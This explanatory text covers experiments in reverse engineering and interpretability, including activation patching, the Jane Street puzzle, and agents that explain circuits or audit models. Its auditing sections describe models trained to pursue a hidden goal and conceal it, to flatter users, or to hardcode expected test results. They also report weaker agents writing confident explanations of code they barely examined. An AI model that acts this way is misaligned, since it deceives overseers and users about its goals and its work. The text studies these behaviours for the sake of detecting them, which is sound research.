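When a graph doesn't show why a model refused a request, the auditor can change something inside the model and see whether the refusal goes away. Reverse engineers run similar small experiments on programs after scanning them and forming a specific question. Both kinds of experiment can mislead, and those on networks are harder to interpret.

### Experiments on programs

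The simplest experiment is to change the input, but this helps only if the competing guesses predict different results. The function that confused Nguyen and colleagues' students adds the last three numbers of a sequence, while the Fibonacci function adds the last two. Both sequences contain 1, 1, 2, so someone who tried only small inputs could confirm the wrong guess several times. The next number is 3 in the Fibonacci sequence and 4 in the other, so one run at that point distinguishes them.

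An analyst can also learn about a program they can't open by sending it inputs and observing how it responds. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yona gives the example of typing a backtick, a punctuation mark, into a text box on a website. If the server returns an error, it probably passes the text to a SQL database. A password check that stops at the first wrong character takes slightly longer the more characters it matches first, so an attacker can time the responses to find the password one character at a time.

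With a debugger, the analyst can pause the program at a breakpoint and look at the values it is using. The analyst can also patch the program by overwriting an instruction, then run the changed version. Suppose someone studying the copy of Photoshop suspects that one conditional jump decides whether the program accepts a serial number. They can change the jump so the program always continues as if the number were right, then type a wrong one. If the pop-up no longer appears, the jump affects whether the program shows it. This does not show how the program checks a number, and another check may come later.

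An analyst can also compare the program's output with that of a known implementation, as the one who suspected Blowfish did. A match on a long output is strong evidence that the guess is right, because two different encryption methods almost never produce the same bytes.

Some experiments make a system do things it never normally does. Yona describes processors that, when given too little power, can still add numbers but fail to read memory. A password check may then compare the attacker's input with zeros instead of the real password, so typing zeros opens the device. The attacker only needs to get in, but someone who took this as evidence of how the check normally works would wrongly conclude that the password was zero.

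### Program slicing

Before running an experiment, a programmer can work out which lines could be responsible for a wrong value. Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, called these lines a slice. The programmer chooses a line and one or more variables, then deletes every statement that can't affect those variables at that line. What remains is a smaller program that gives them the same values. This example is adapted from Weiser's:

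```
1  read(x, y)
2  total := 0
3  sum := 0
4  if x <= 1 then
5      sum := y
6  else
7      read(z)
8      total := x * y
9  write(total, sum)
```

If `total` is wrong at line 9, the programmer works backwards. Lines 2 and 8 set `total`, line 8 uses values from line 1, and the condition on line 4 decides whether line 8 runs. The slice therefore keeps lines 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the programmer can ignore the rest.

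No tool can always find the smallest possible slice, so slicing tools keep every statement that might affect the result. Weiser's first tool produced slices averaging 100 lines from a 380-line program. But it could remove almost nothing from a 15-line routine for multiplying matrices, because nearly every statement affected the product. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so an exact slice of one would usually contain most of the network. Attribution avoids this by ranking influences and dropping the small ones, which makes its results shorter but less certain.

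Weiser also tested whether programmers slice in their heads. Twenty-one experienced programmers each debugged three programs of 75 to 150 lines. They then looked at short fragments with changed variable names and judged whether each had been in the programs. They recognised the slice relevant to the bug in almost half of the 63 cases, about as often as they recognised blocks of adjacent lines and much more often than other scattered lines. They had probably put the slice together while looking for the bug.

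A slice can still contain a lot of code that is little help to a reader. *Thin Slicing* (2007) attributes this to Weiser's definition, which includes every statement that could affect the chosen value. A dynamic slice is smaller because it covers only what happened in one run. *Programmers Should Still Use Slices When Debugging* uses 37 real bugs in C programs to compare dynamic slices with statistical debugging, which ranks lines by how suspicious they look. A programmer following the slice would have to examine 14% of the code on average before reaching the bug, compared with 30% for the statistical ranking. Looking at the five most suspicious lines first and then switching to the slice reduced the average to 11%. These figures count lines, which may not predict how long a person would take.

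### Asking why a program did something

Most debugging tools require the programmer to pick a suspicious piece of code first, and programmers often pick the wrong one. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes a debugger that starts from the program's output instead. The programmer chooses a "why did" or "why didn't" question from a menu, and the tool displays the chain of events behind the answer.

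One participant was making a Pac-Man game in Alice, a system for programming 3D animations, and Pac did not shrink when the ghost touched him. The participant asked the Whyline why not, and it showed that a condition was false because Pac had already eaten the big dot, which stopped the ghost from chasing him. The code was working as intended, so the participant avoided searching for a bug.

Five people had 90 minutes to build this game with the Whyline, and Ko and Myers compared them with four people from an earlier study who had worked on it without the tool. In six debugging situations that both groups encountered, the Whyline cut debugging time by an average factor of 7.8. Its users also completed an average of 3.2 of the game's six parts, compared with 2.25 for the other group. But the comparison covered only nine people, and Ko and Myers kept improving the tool between sessions. The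 first user found it helpful for none of three questions, and the last found it helpful for all five.

The second study, in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009), is better evidence. Twenty master's students had up to 30 minutes for each of two real bugs in ArgoUML, a design program with 150,000 lines of code. Half used the Whyline, and half used an ordinary breakpoint debugger with the same interface. The first task was to find the code behind an unwanted checkbox. The second was to explain why a list left out a class with the same name as another.

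| | Whyline | Breakpoint debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the first task | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Solved the second task | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Text searches, first task (median) | 0.5 | 7 |
| Text searches, second task (median) | 1 | 8 |

Whyline users finished the first task in about half the time taken by the control group, who used an ordinary debugger. On the second, the time limit affected both groups, and their times did not differ. People in the control group sometimes read the method that contained the bug, decided it was unimportant and never came back to it. Neither group could edit the program, which probably hurt the control group more, since changing code is a common way to debug.

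The Whyline helped people find the faulty code but not understand what was wrong with it. In slides about the tool, Ko adds that its questions are worded only as clearly as the names in the program. In the Java version, where some answers took up to a minute, participants rarely asked "why didn't" questions. Attribution graphs have a similar gap because they leave out inactive features.

*Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020) suggests that knowing where to look may not be enough to fix a bug. Twenty developers each debugged three web programs of about 40 lines. They had no help with one program, two suggested locations for the bug in another, and two suggested explanations of the bug in the third. One suggestion in each pair was wrong. The developers fixed 11 of 20 programs without help, 13 with locations and 16 with explanations. Adjusted for experience and task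 difficulty, the odds of success were about six times as high with explanations as without help, while locations made no significant difference.

Developers without help struggled to come up with explanations, and only 15 of the 38 they gave were right. Locations probably mattered less here than in ArgoUML because 40 lines leave little to search. Attribution mainly gives an auditor locations, so a tool that also suggested explanations to test could be more useful, even if some were wrong.

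### Ablation, steering and activation patching

Ablation tests a component of a network by removing its contribution. The researcher replaces the component's activation with zero, its average, or its value on an unrelated input, and checks whether the network's behaviour changes.

Steering pushes the network's activations in a chosen direction. In one version, tested by Liu and Chen (2026) in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, the researcher averages the activations for two kinds of prompt and adds the difference:

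new activation = old activation + α × (average for the second kind − average for the first)

The number α sets the strength. If the first kind of prompt is about men and the second about women, steering might make a model continue "The king from Paris said that" with "she".

Activation patching copies an activation from one run to another. In an example from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation taken from the clean run. If the model is now more likely to output "Paris", that component carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

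To measure the effect, the researcher subtracts the model's raw score for "Rome" from its raw score for "Paris" in each run and calculates

share restored = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

With scores of 4.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, this is

(2.5 − (−1.0)) ÷ (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.5 ÷ 5.0 = 0.7

so the component restores 70% of the behaviour. As *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes, the result can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patch may overshoot the clean run or push the model further the wrong way.

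The result depends on the choice of measure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the three scores above would give "Paris" probabilities of 98%, 27% and 92%. Applying the same formula to these probabilities would give 0.92 instead of 0.7.

The direction of the patch matters too. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run shows whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run shows whether the behaviour depends on it. These tests can disagree, as they do when two components supply the same information or work only together:

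| Patch to one component | Either component is enough | Both components are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation into the corrupted run | Restores the behaviour | No effect |
| Corrupted activation into the clean run | No effect | Removes the behaviour |

A researcher who ran only one of these tests could miss both components. More generally, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan and Arbour, 2026) shows that a component's patching score also depends on the state of other components. In GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John, this dependence hid some components and made others seem more important than they were.

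Patching every component separately takes one run of the model for each. A cheaper method estimates the effect of each patch as

(clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

where the gradient comes from the corrupted run, as *Conversations* (2025), a paper on steering, explains. One backward pass through the network provides the gradients for all the components at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using such estimates to find candidates and exact patching to confirm them. It also describes patching as a way to reach "rigorous causal proof", which seems too strong, since even an exact patch can give a misleading result.

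### Components that seem to compensate

Ablating an important component sometimes changes the output surprisingly little. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, another layer's effect increased and made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar partial compensation for single attention heads across model families and sizes. An auditor who saw only a small change could wrongly conclude that the component does little.

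It is odd that networks should have backups, because nobody ablates a model during ordinary use. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that what looks like a backup is usually a component that was already counteracting the ablated one, and that it seems to switch on because the ablation removes the effect it opposed.

They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion weights judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the effect. The researchers moved these neurons between their normal activation and their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, using a dose λ. The normal activation is λ = 1, the midpoint is λ = 0, and the opposite activation is λ = −1. Within this range, a later unit's contribution to the right answer was roughly

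contribution = *b* + γλ

where *b* and γ are constants for that unit. Suppose *b* is 0 and γ is −2. The unit normally contributes −2, so it works against the right answer. At λ = 0 it contributes nothing, and at λ = −1 it contributes 2. It seems to come to the rescue, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of the 68 pushed against the core. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. But they tested these units on only one task and chose units linked to words about truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not be typical. They also found seven attention heads in GPT-2 that behaved the same way on sentences like the one about Mary and John.

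The dose also shows why setting an activation to zero may not remove the information it carries. For any replacement value,

λ = (replacement − midpoint) ÷ (normal − midpoint)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, and λ is scaled so that the true statement is at 1 and the false one is at −1. Replacing the 5 with 0 gives λ = −1.5, which goes past the activation for the false statement. If the two activations are 5 and −5, the same replacement gives λ = 0, the midpoint between them. The same ablation is therefore a different experiment on each pair of prompts. Testing several values of λ takes more runs, but it would show an auditor whether a component's effect changes abruptly or steadily.

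### The right answer for the wrong reason

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces, much like the processor with too little power. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods do this. The unusual state is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate a hidden circuit that the network does not normally use. The experiment then seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis, when the result actually comes from that circuit.

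A natural precaution is to distrust activations that are far from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a tool for studying the models that score answers during training, flags patches on this basis. Liu and Chen tested whether distance is a good warning by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. The researchers could switch the pathways off to see exactly which interventions depended on them.

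Distance from normal activations was a poor guide to whether a successful intervention was genuine. On a task where the model chose "he" or "she", successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine interventions were. Two common distance measures therefore did worse than chance on this task in every model. The measure that reward-lens uses gave inconsistent results, although Liu and Chen did not test the tool itself.

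They had more success looking at what happens after the intervention. Their test forces later neurons back into the range they show in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test worked well when a planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

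Interventions that researchers find by optimisation seem especially risky. One method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction until swapping the activations along it changes the answer. When the planted pathways in the "he" or "she" task drove neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes relied mainly on those pathways, which offered an easier route to changing the answer than the model's own.

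The results for unmodified models were more reassuring, with at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relying heavily on neurons outside their normal range. But checking for out-of-range neurons caught no more than 2.6% of cases where a planted pathway used unusual combinations of normal values, so it would probably miss natural pathways of this kind too. An auditor can reasonably start with patches copied from real runs and treat a trained direction as weaker evidence until other tests support it.

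The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several kinds of evidence that a circuit is real: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the result holds on new examples. The standard is sensible, but a real circuit can fail the ablation test if other components make up for the loss.

### The Jane Street puzzle

A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows how reading and testing can work together. The firm published a neural network with all its weights and asked people to figure out what it did. The network output 0 for almost every input, including the example "vegetable dog". Jane Street's account follows one solver, a university student named Alex.

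Alex began with the last two layers. All the weights were whole numbers, which ordinary training would not produce, so someone must have built the network by hand. For each of 16 bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), these layers computed

ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1)

where *v* came from the earlier layers and *x* was a fixed number stored in the network. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result depends on how *v* compares with *x*:

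| *v* | First term | Second term | Third term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* − 1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *x* + 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| *x* + 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

The terms keep cancelling for larger values, so this tests whether *v* equals *x*. The network adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, which gives a positive number only if all 16 bytes match. Alex could read the target bytes from the network but did not know which input would produce them.

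He spent hours trying to trace the more than 2,500 earlier layers, then tried to have a computer solve for the input. He rewrote the network as a huge set of equations and inequalities with whole-number unknowns, but the solver never finished. So he simplified the network. He merged the many nodes that only passed a value along into their neighbours, and he merged nodes that had identical inputs. This cut about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. Next he worked out the largest value each node could take and switched to a solver for true-or-false variables. After a day, it had reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 but got no further.

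Alex then reasoned that the puzzle had to be solvable, but that its creator had apparently chosen a function a solver could not reverse. Hash functions fit this description. They turn a text into a number of fixed length, and usually the only practical way to recover the text is to try many candidates. In a plot of the layers' widths, Alex saw the same pattern repeated 32 times. He asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions used 32 blocks of computation, and found that nearly all did.

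To find out which hash function the network used, Alex gave it some text, hashed the same text with separate programs for several candidates, and compared the results with the second-to-last layer. Only MD5 matched. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, so an unrelated function would match one by chance about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries.

That still didn't prove that the network always computed MD5, and its results were wrong on inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex recorded the intermediate values in an ordinary MD5 program, searched for them in the network's 32 blocks, and matched the neurons to the program's variables. He could then trace where the network diverged from the program. The network had to store the input's length in bits across four bytes. For 48 characters, or 384 bits, the bytes should have been 128, 1, 0 and 0, but the network stored 384, 0, 0 and 0.

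This took two days, and Alex hoped to use the error to reverse the hash. He wrote to Jane Street and learned that the error was an accident. The intended last step was to guess the text, which was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried this with the 10,000 most common words. He was right about MD5, but his list was too short, and a longer one produced the answer. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) explains that the answer was "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay on AI research.

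Bottom-up reading of the last two layers gave Alex the target number and showed him where to find the hidden function's output, which he needed for the comparison. Most of the later simplification did little except show that a general solver would not work. The repeated blocks were a beacon for a hash function, and together with the guess about the creator's intentions they narrowed the possibilities to a short list. The other candidates had the same number of blocks, so Alex needed the comparison to identify MD5. Checking longer inputs then showed where the match ended.

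### What a trained network lacks

Much of this depended on the network being handmade. Alex could merge many nodes without changing any results because each had only one incoming connection, with a weight of exactly 1, and every value in the network was a whole number. Ordinary training rarely produces such nodes, so the same rules would remove very little from a trained network. A trained network also has no puzzle-maker whose intentions the reader could guess.

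The comparison with MD5 would also be hard to repeat for a language model. MD5 has a published definition and free programs that compute it, but most behaviours of a language model have no such reference version. Even where one exists, matching outputs do not reveal the method. For example, comparing a network's answers with ordinary addition would not show whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Alex got much better evidence about the mechanism from matching individual neurons to MD5's variables than from the matching hash.

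Testing a guess about a hash function gives an unusually clear result, because a wrong guess produces a completely different number. A guess about a trained network, however, may predict its behaviour 90% of the time. The failures in the other 10% could mean that the guess is wrong or incomplete, or that the network itself makes mistakes.

Trained networks can still be good practice if someone knows the rule behind their training data. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes puzzles where solvers had to work out the rule and explain how the network applied it. The puzzles' creator confirmed the solution. The solvers also tested their explanation with interventions and with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

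Jane Street later made another puzzle with a trained network, but of an easier kind. According to *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solvers received the network's layers out of order, along with 10,000 data points, and had to restore the original order. They did not have to explain what the network had learned.

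## Language models as reading assistants

Many reverse engineers now use language models for quick help, as Alex did when he asked ChatGPT about hash functions. Some models can also reverse engineer a small program on their own, and researchers have begun giving them neural networks to study.

### Reverse engineers with an assistant

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About a third used them sometimes, and another third often or always. Most (68%) found them occasionally helpful, 25% highly helpful, and 7% unhelpful. The most common use was summarizing a function, which 64% reported. Only 17% used them to look for vulnerabilities.

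Forty-eight of these people then took part in an experiment. Half called themselves experts and half novices. Each worked on two binaries with 26 functions and a little over 400 lines of code. One was a server with its own encrypted protocol, and the other was a file manager that encrypted its users' files. Participants had to explain in writing, without running the programs, how someone could read a protected file. They had a language model for one of the two binaries, chosen at random. They could right-click on a function and have the model summarise it, rename it or its variables, identify a well-known algorithm, or look for vulnerabilities. They could also chat with the model.

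Two researchers scored each explanation out of 8. The paper divides this score by the minutes spent and calls the result an understanding rate. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without a model and 0.07 with one, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. With a model, they no longer differed significantly from the experts, who gained little from one.

The 98% figure should be read with caution because the paper elsewhere gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, and a rise from 0.06 to 0.07 would be much smaller. A higher rate can also mean that people finished sooner rather than that they understood more. With only 24 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that novices with a model did as well as experts. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of the same generation, so a current assistant might help experts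 too.

The models did best on standard algorithms. They correctly named 85% of the 13 functions that implemented published methods, such as Base64 decoding, compared with 66% for people. The paper calls this difference significant but prints p = 0.4, which would not be significant and may be a misprint for 0.04. On 37 other functions, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

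Experts with a model spent less time on four functions that contained standard algorithms. Basque and colleagues report that these experts were at least 248% faster, which cannot mean a 248% cut in time, but their abstract gives the figure as up to 2.4 times as fast. On two functions with custom logic, experts with a model took at least three times as long as those without one. The researchers suggest that the experts spent the time they had saved on the harder code, so the slowdown does not necessarily mean that the model confused them.

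A model clearly hurt the work of three participants. When they asked for vulnerabilities, it suggested that the server had a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets data spill into neighbouring memory. The flaw did not exist, but all three reported it, and each spent more than three times as long as average on the function in question. People who used the vulnerability feature more also tended to score lower, although people who were already struggling may have been more likely to try it.

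Of the 20 explanations that contained a misunderstanding, ten came from people with a model and ten from people without one. EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, says in an online summary that models' suggestions misled people in about 20% of sessions, but the paper's own count does not support this.

### Names made by hand and by machine

Participants who named more functions and variables, wrote more comments and worked out more types by hand tended to understand the programs better. The names and notes that a model inserted showed no such relationship, although there were many of them. With a model, the average number of these items rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. (These are increases of 56% and 63%, not the "at least 66%" in the abstract.)

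Basque and colleagues think choosing a name helps because it makes a person commit to a guess about what a function does. But understanding could also come first, since people find a function easier to name once they understand it. The study can't separate these explanations because it did not assign anyone to name things by hand.

Participants often asked the language model to summarize a function and then renamed the function themselves. Those who did this more tended to have higher understanding rates. This suggests that a model's description can help if the reader then does something with it, though the habit may not have caused the higher rates.

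The researchers also compared the ten best and ten worst performers among people using a model. The best asked for help 29 times on average and the worst 37 times, a difference that was not significant. But the best asked 1.7 times per function and the worst 3.4 times. Nine of the ten best generally asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it. Across all participants, 11 worked this way according to the paper's text, or 14 according to a chart.

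Someone who understands a function after the first answer has no reason to ask again. The groups also differed in experience, as nine of the ten worst performers were novices, compared with five of the ten best. Asking early and then thinking for oneself may still be good advice, but this comparison doesn't show that it improves performance.

### Models that reverse engineer on their own

*SoK* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 papers and 18 open-source projects on language models in reverse engineering and found that they were hard to compare because they lacked common benchmarks. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) allowed a more direct comparison by giving Basque and colleagues' two binaries to nine language models. Each model worked as an agent, choosing and using tools by itself over many steps. It had the same decompiler as the human participants and,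 like them, could not run the programs. The table gives average scores over five attempts, using seven of the original eight points.

| | Server | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten worst people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

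The three best models needed about 11 minutes per program, while the ten best people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager. So by late 2026, the strongest models could understand a small, unobfuscated program about as well as the best human participants, and much faster. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Ahmed tested on image classifiers, may do better.

This result covers only two programs, and their source code was public before some of the models were trained, so those models may have seen it. Larger programs are also a problem for agents that try to read everything. Doria and colleagues decompiled real software and checked whether the code fitted into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Even a million-token window was too small for 39% of the Windows applications, but for only 2% of the Linux system programs. In April 2026,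 Won and colleagues found that language models still had difficulty recovering names and types from stripped binaries.

The best models read differently from people. On the server, only 8% of their function views were repeats, compared with 86% for the best people. The models mostly jumped between functions that did not call each other. They also never renamed anything or wrote a comment, although they had tools for both. Doria and colleagues suggest that the models did not need notes because everything they had read was still in their context window.

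Readable code still reduced the models' work. When the researchers replaced the decompiler's output with the original source, the share of functions that the three best models opened fell from 89% to 65% for the server and from 73% to 33% for the file manager. Their scores stayed about the same. The source restores types and structure as well as names, so the experiment does not show how much each helped.

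Some of the weaker models produced convincing reports about code they had hardly looked at. Seventeen attempts scored zero, and in 12 the model made at most two useful tool calls before it wrote a complete explanation. All 12 came from open-weight models. Someone who read only the reports could have missed this, but it was obvious from the record of tool calls.

### Agents that explain circuits

Language models already label features in bulk. Researchers have since built agents that do more of an interpretability researcher's job by observing a component, guessing its role and testing the guess.

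In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested one such agent, HyVE, on 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The programs provided a correct answer for each of 163 components. HyVE received the circuit, meaning the relevant components, and had to explain what each one did. It could write and run its own code for ablation and activation patching.

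HyVE classified components best with Claude Sonnet 4.6, putting 79% into the right one of five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. It described the networks' overall tasks best with Gemini 3.1 Pro, getting 83% right. But it was also given examples of each network's inputs and outputs, which may have been enough on their own to reveal some of the tasks. HyVE's detailed descriptions of components were less accurate, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

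The stronger models usually based their first guesses on what they had observed. They failed more often later, when they left gaps in their test plans, wrote code that did not run, or never reached a conclusion. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in an ordinary language model, Llama 3 8B. Claude correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten components.

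Testing agents on published circuits is less reliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explain circuits from six earlier studies. It made about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations often matched the experts'. But a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation did about as well. Claude had also memorised at least one of the circuits, the one in GPT-2 small that completes sentences about Mary and John. Without running anything, it could list particular attention heads and say what they did.

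Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence at all by mixing shuffled results into the experimental results for this circuit. Accuracy fell substantially only once the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture. So memory alone did not explain the agent's accuracy, although it may have helped when the evidence was only partly wrong.

The published answers were not always right either. Researchers had described one attention head in another model as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described the head more accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published label.

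Haklay and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't require an expert's answer for comparison. If an agent groups two attention heads as doing the same job, researchers can swap the heads' weights and see whether the model's predictions change. The agent's groups did better than random groups, but usually worse than groups made by experts. The test can show that two heads are interchangeable, but not that the agent has described their job correctly.

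### Agents that conduct audits

Auditing a model is harder than explaining a circuit because nobody tells the agent where to look. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three auditing agents in 2025. The first, an investigator, looks for a hidden goal by talking to the model, using interpretability tools and searching the training data. The second builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and the third holds hundreds of conversations with the model to look for anything worrying.

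Anthropic tried the investigator on a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and keep it secret. A single run found the goal 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses, so Anthropic ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would find the goal with probability

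1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 75%

but someone would still have to recognise the right answer among ten reports.

In 88% of runs, the test-building agent produced tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many transcripts that a person had to review. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, especially for the investigator, because Anthropic developed and tested it on the same model.

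*AuditBench* has many more target models, 56 in all. To make them, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to teach each copy not to admit the behaviour.

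The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model. It could always chat with the target, and in each test the researchers gave it at most one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

Several of the tools get the target model to write something other than a normal reply. Prefilling means writing the start of the target's answer and letting the target continue from there. User sampling has the target write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside a chat. In the more elaborate versions, a helper model writes many different prompts and runs them all.

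| Tool in addition to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with prompts by the auditor | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with prompts by a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Records of conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
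| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The success rates are generous, since a real auditor with ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would still have to check them. The rates also depended heavily on how the audited models were trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training.

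### Good evidence that does not help the agent

Tools that read or change activations sometimes helped the agent. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. In the easiest group, the agent found one planted behaviour, scepticism towards laws regulating AI, in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance. With prompts from a helper model, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16.

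Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on a subset of the models by checking whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this check often failed to help the agent. They call this a "tool-to-agent gap". One reason is that the agent hardly used some tools. When it had a tool for plain text completion, it never called it in two thirds of its audits.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. When the agent had another agent's records, it questioned the target about a third as often as usual.

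The agent also failed to guess correctly from the evidence it had. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

A more capable agent might use the same evidence better. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The misleading parameter names had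 caused Gemma's errors, much as `replaceChars` led the human developers astray.

In the test, Claude read a conversation and estimated the probability that a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Sometimes it also had one of three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) or natural-language autoencoders (models trained to describe activations in words). None of the tools improved its predictions, even after another model had spent a night trying to improve how Claude used them. They didn't improve predictions by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

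The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For changes that altered the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the connection in only 0.6% of cases. Claude therefore had to guess at causes from a list of concepts, and the conversation already contained many of the same clues.

This result does not apply to steering or activation patching, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that intervene in the model. An agent could have used them to run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result also does not contradict Anthropic's 2025 finding that interpretability tools were key to uncovering the hidden goal. The model with that goal had been trained on documents, and in *AuditBench* such tools were most useful on models trained that way. A November 2026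 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that current tools give interpretability agents no clear gains, but it relies on work by Karvonen and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

For now, an auditor choosing tools for an agent should ask whether the agent finds more with a tool than without it. Showing that the tool's output contains the answer is not enough.

### Dividing the work

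Basque and colleagues' results give some reason for people to keep naming things themselves. But the best models understood the same two programs without naming anything, so naming probably matters because of how people learn and remember. An assistant can do the labelling when an audit only needs a list of suspicious behaviours, but a person who has to explain and defend a conclusion needs to understand the parts it depends on.

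In a large model, an assistant has to do most of the labelling and narrow down the list of features. It can also identify familiar patterns such as induction heads, which resemble the standard algorithms that assistants named well. The person could then label the few features that matter most before reading the assistant's labels, which would take five hours for thirty features at ten minutes each. Where the two labels disagree, an experiment is probably worthwhile.

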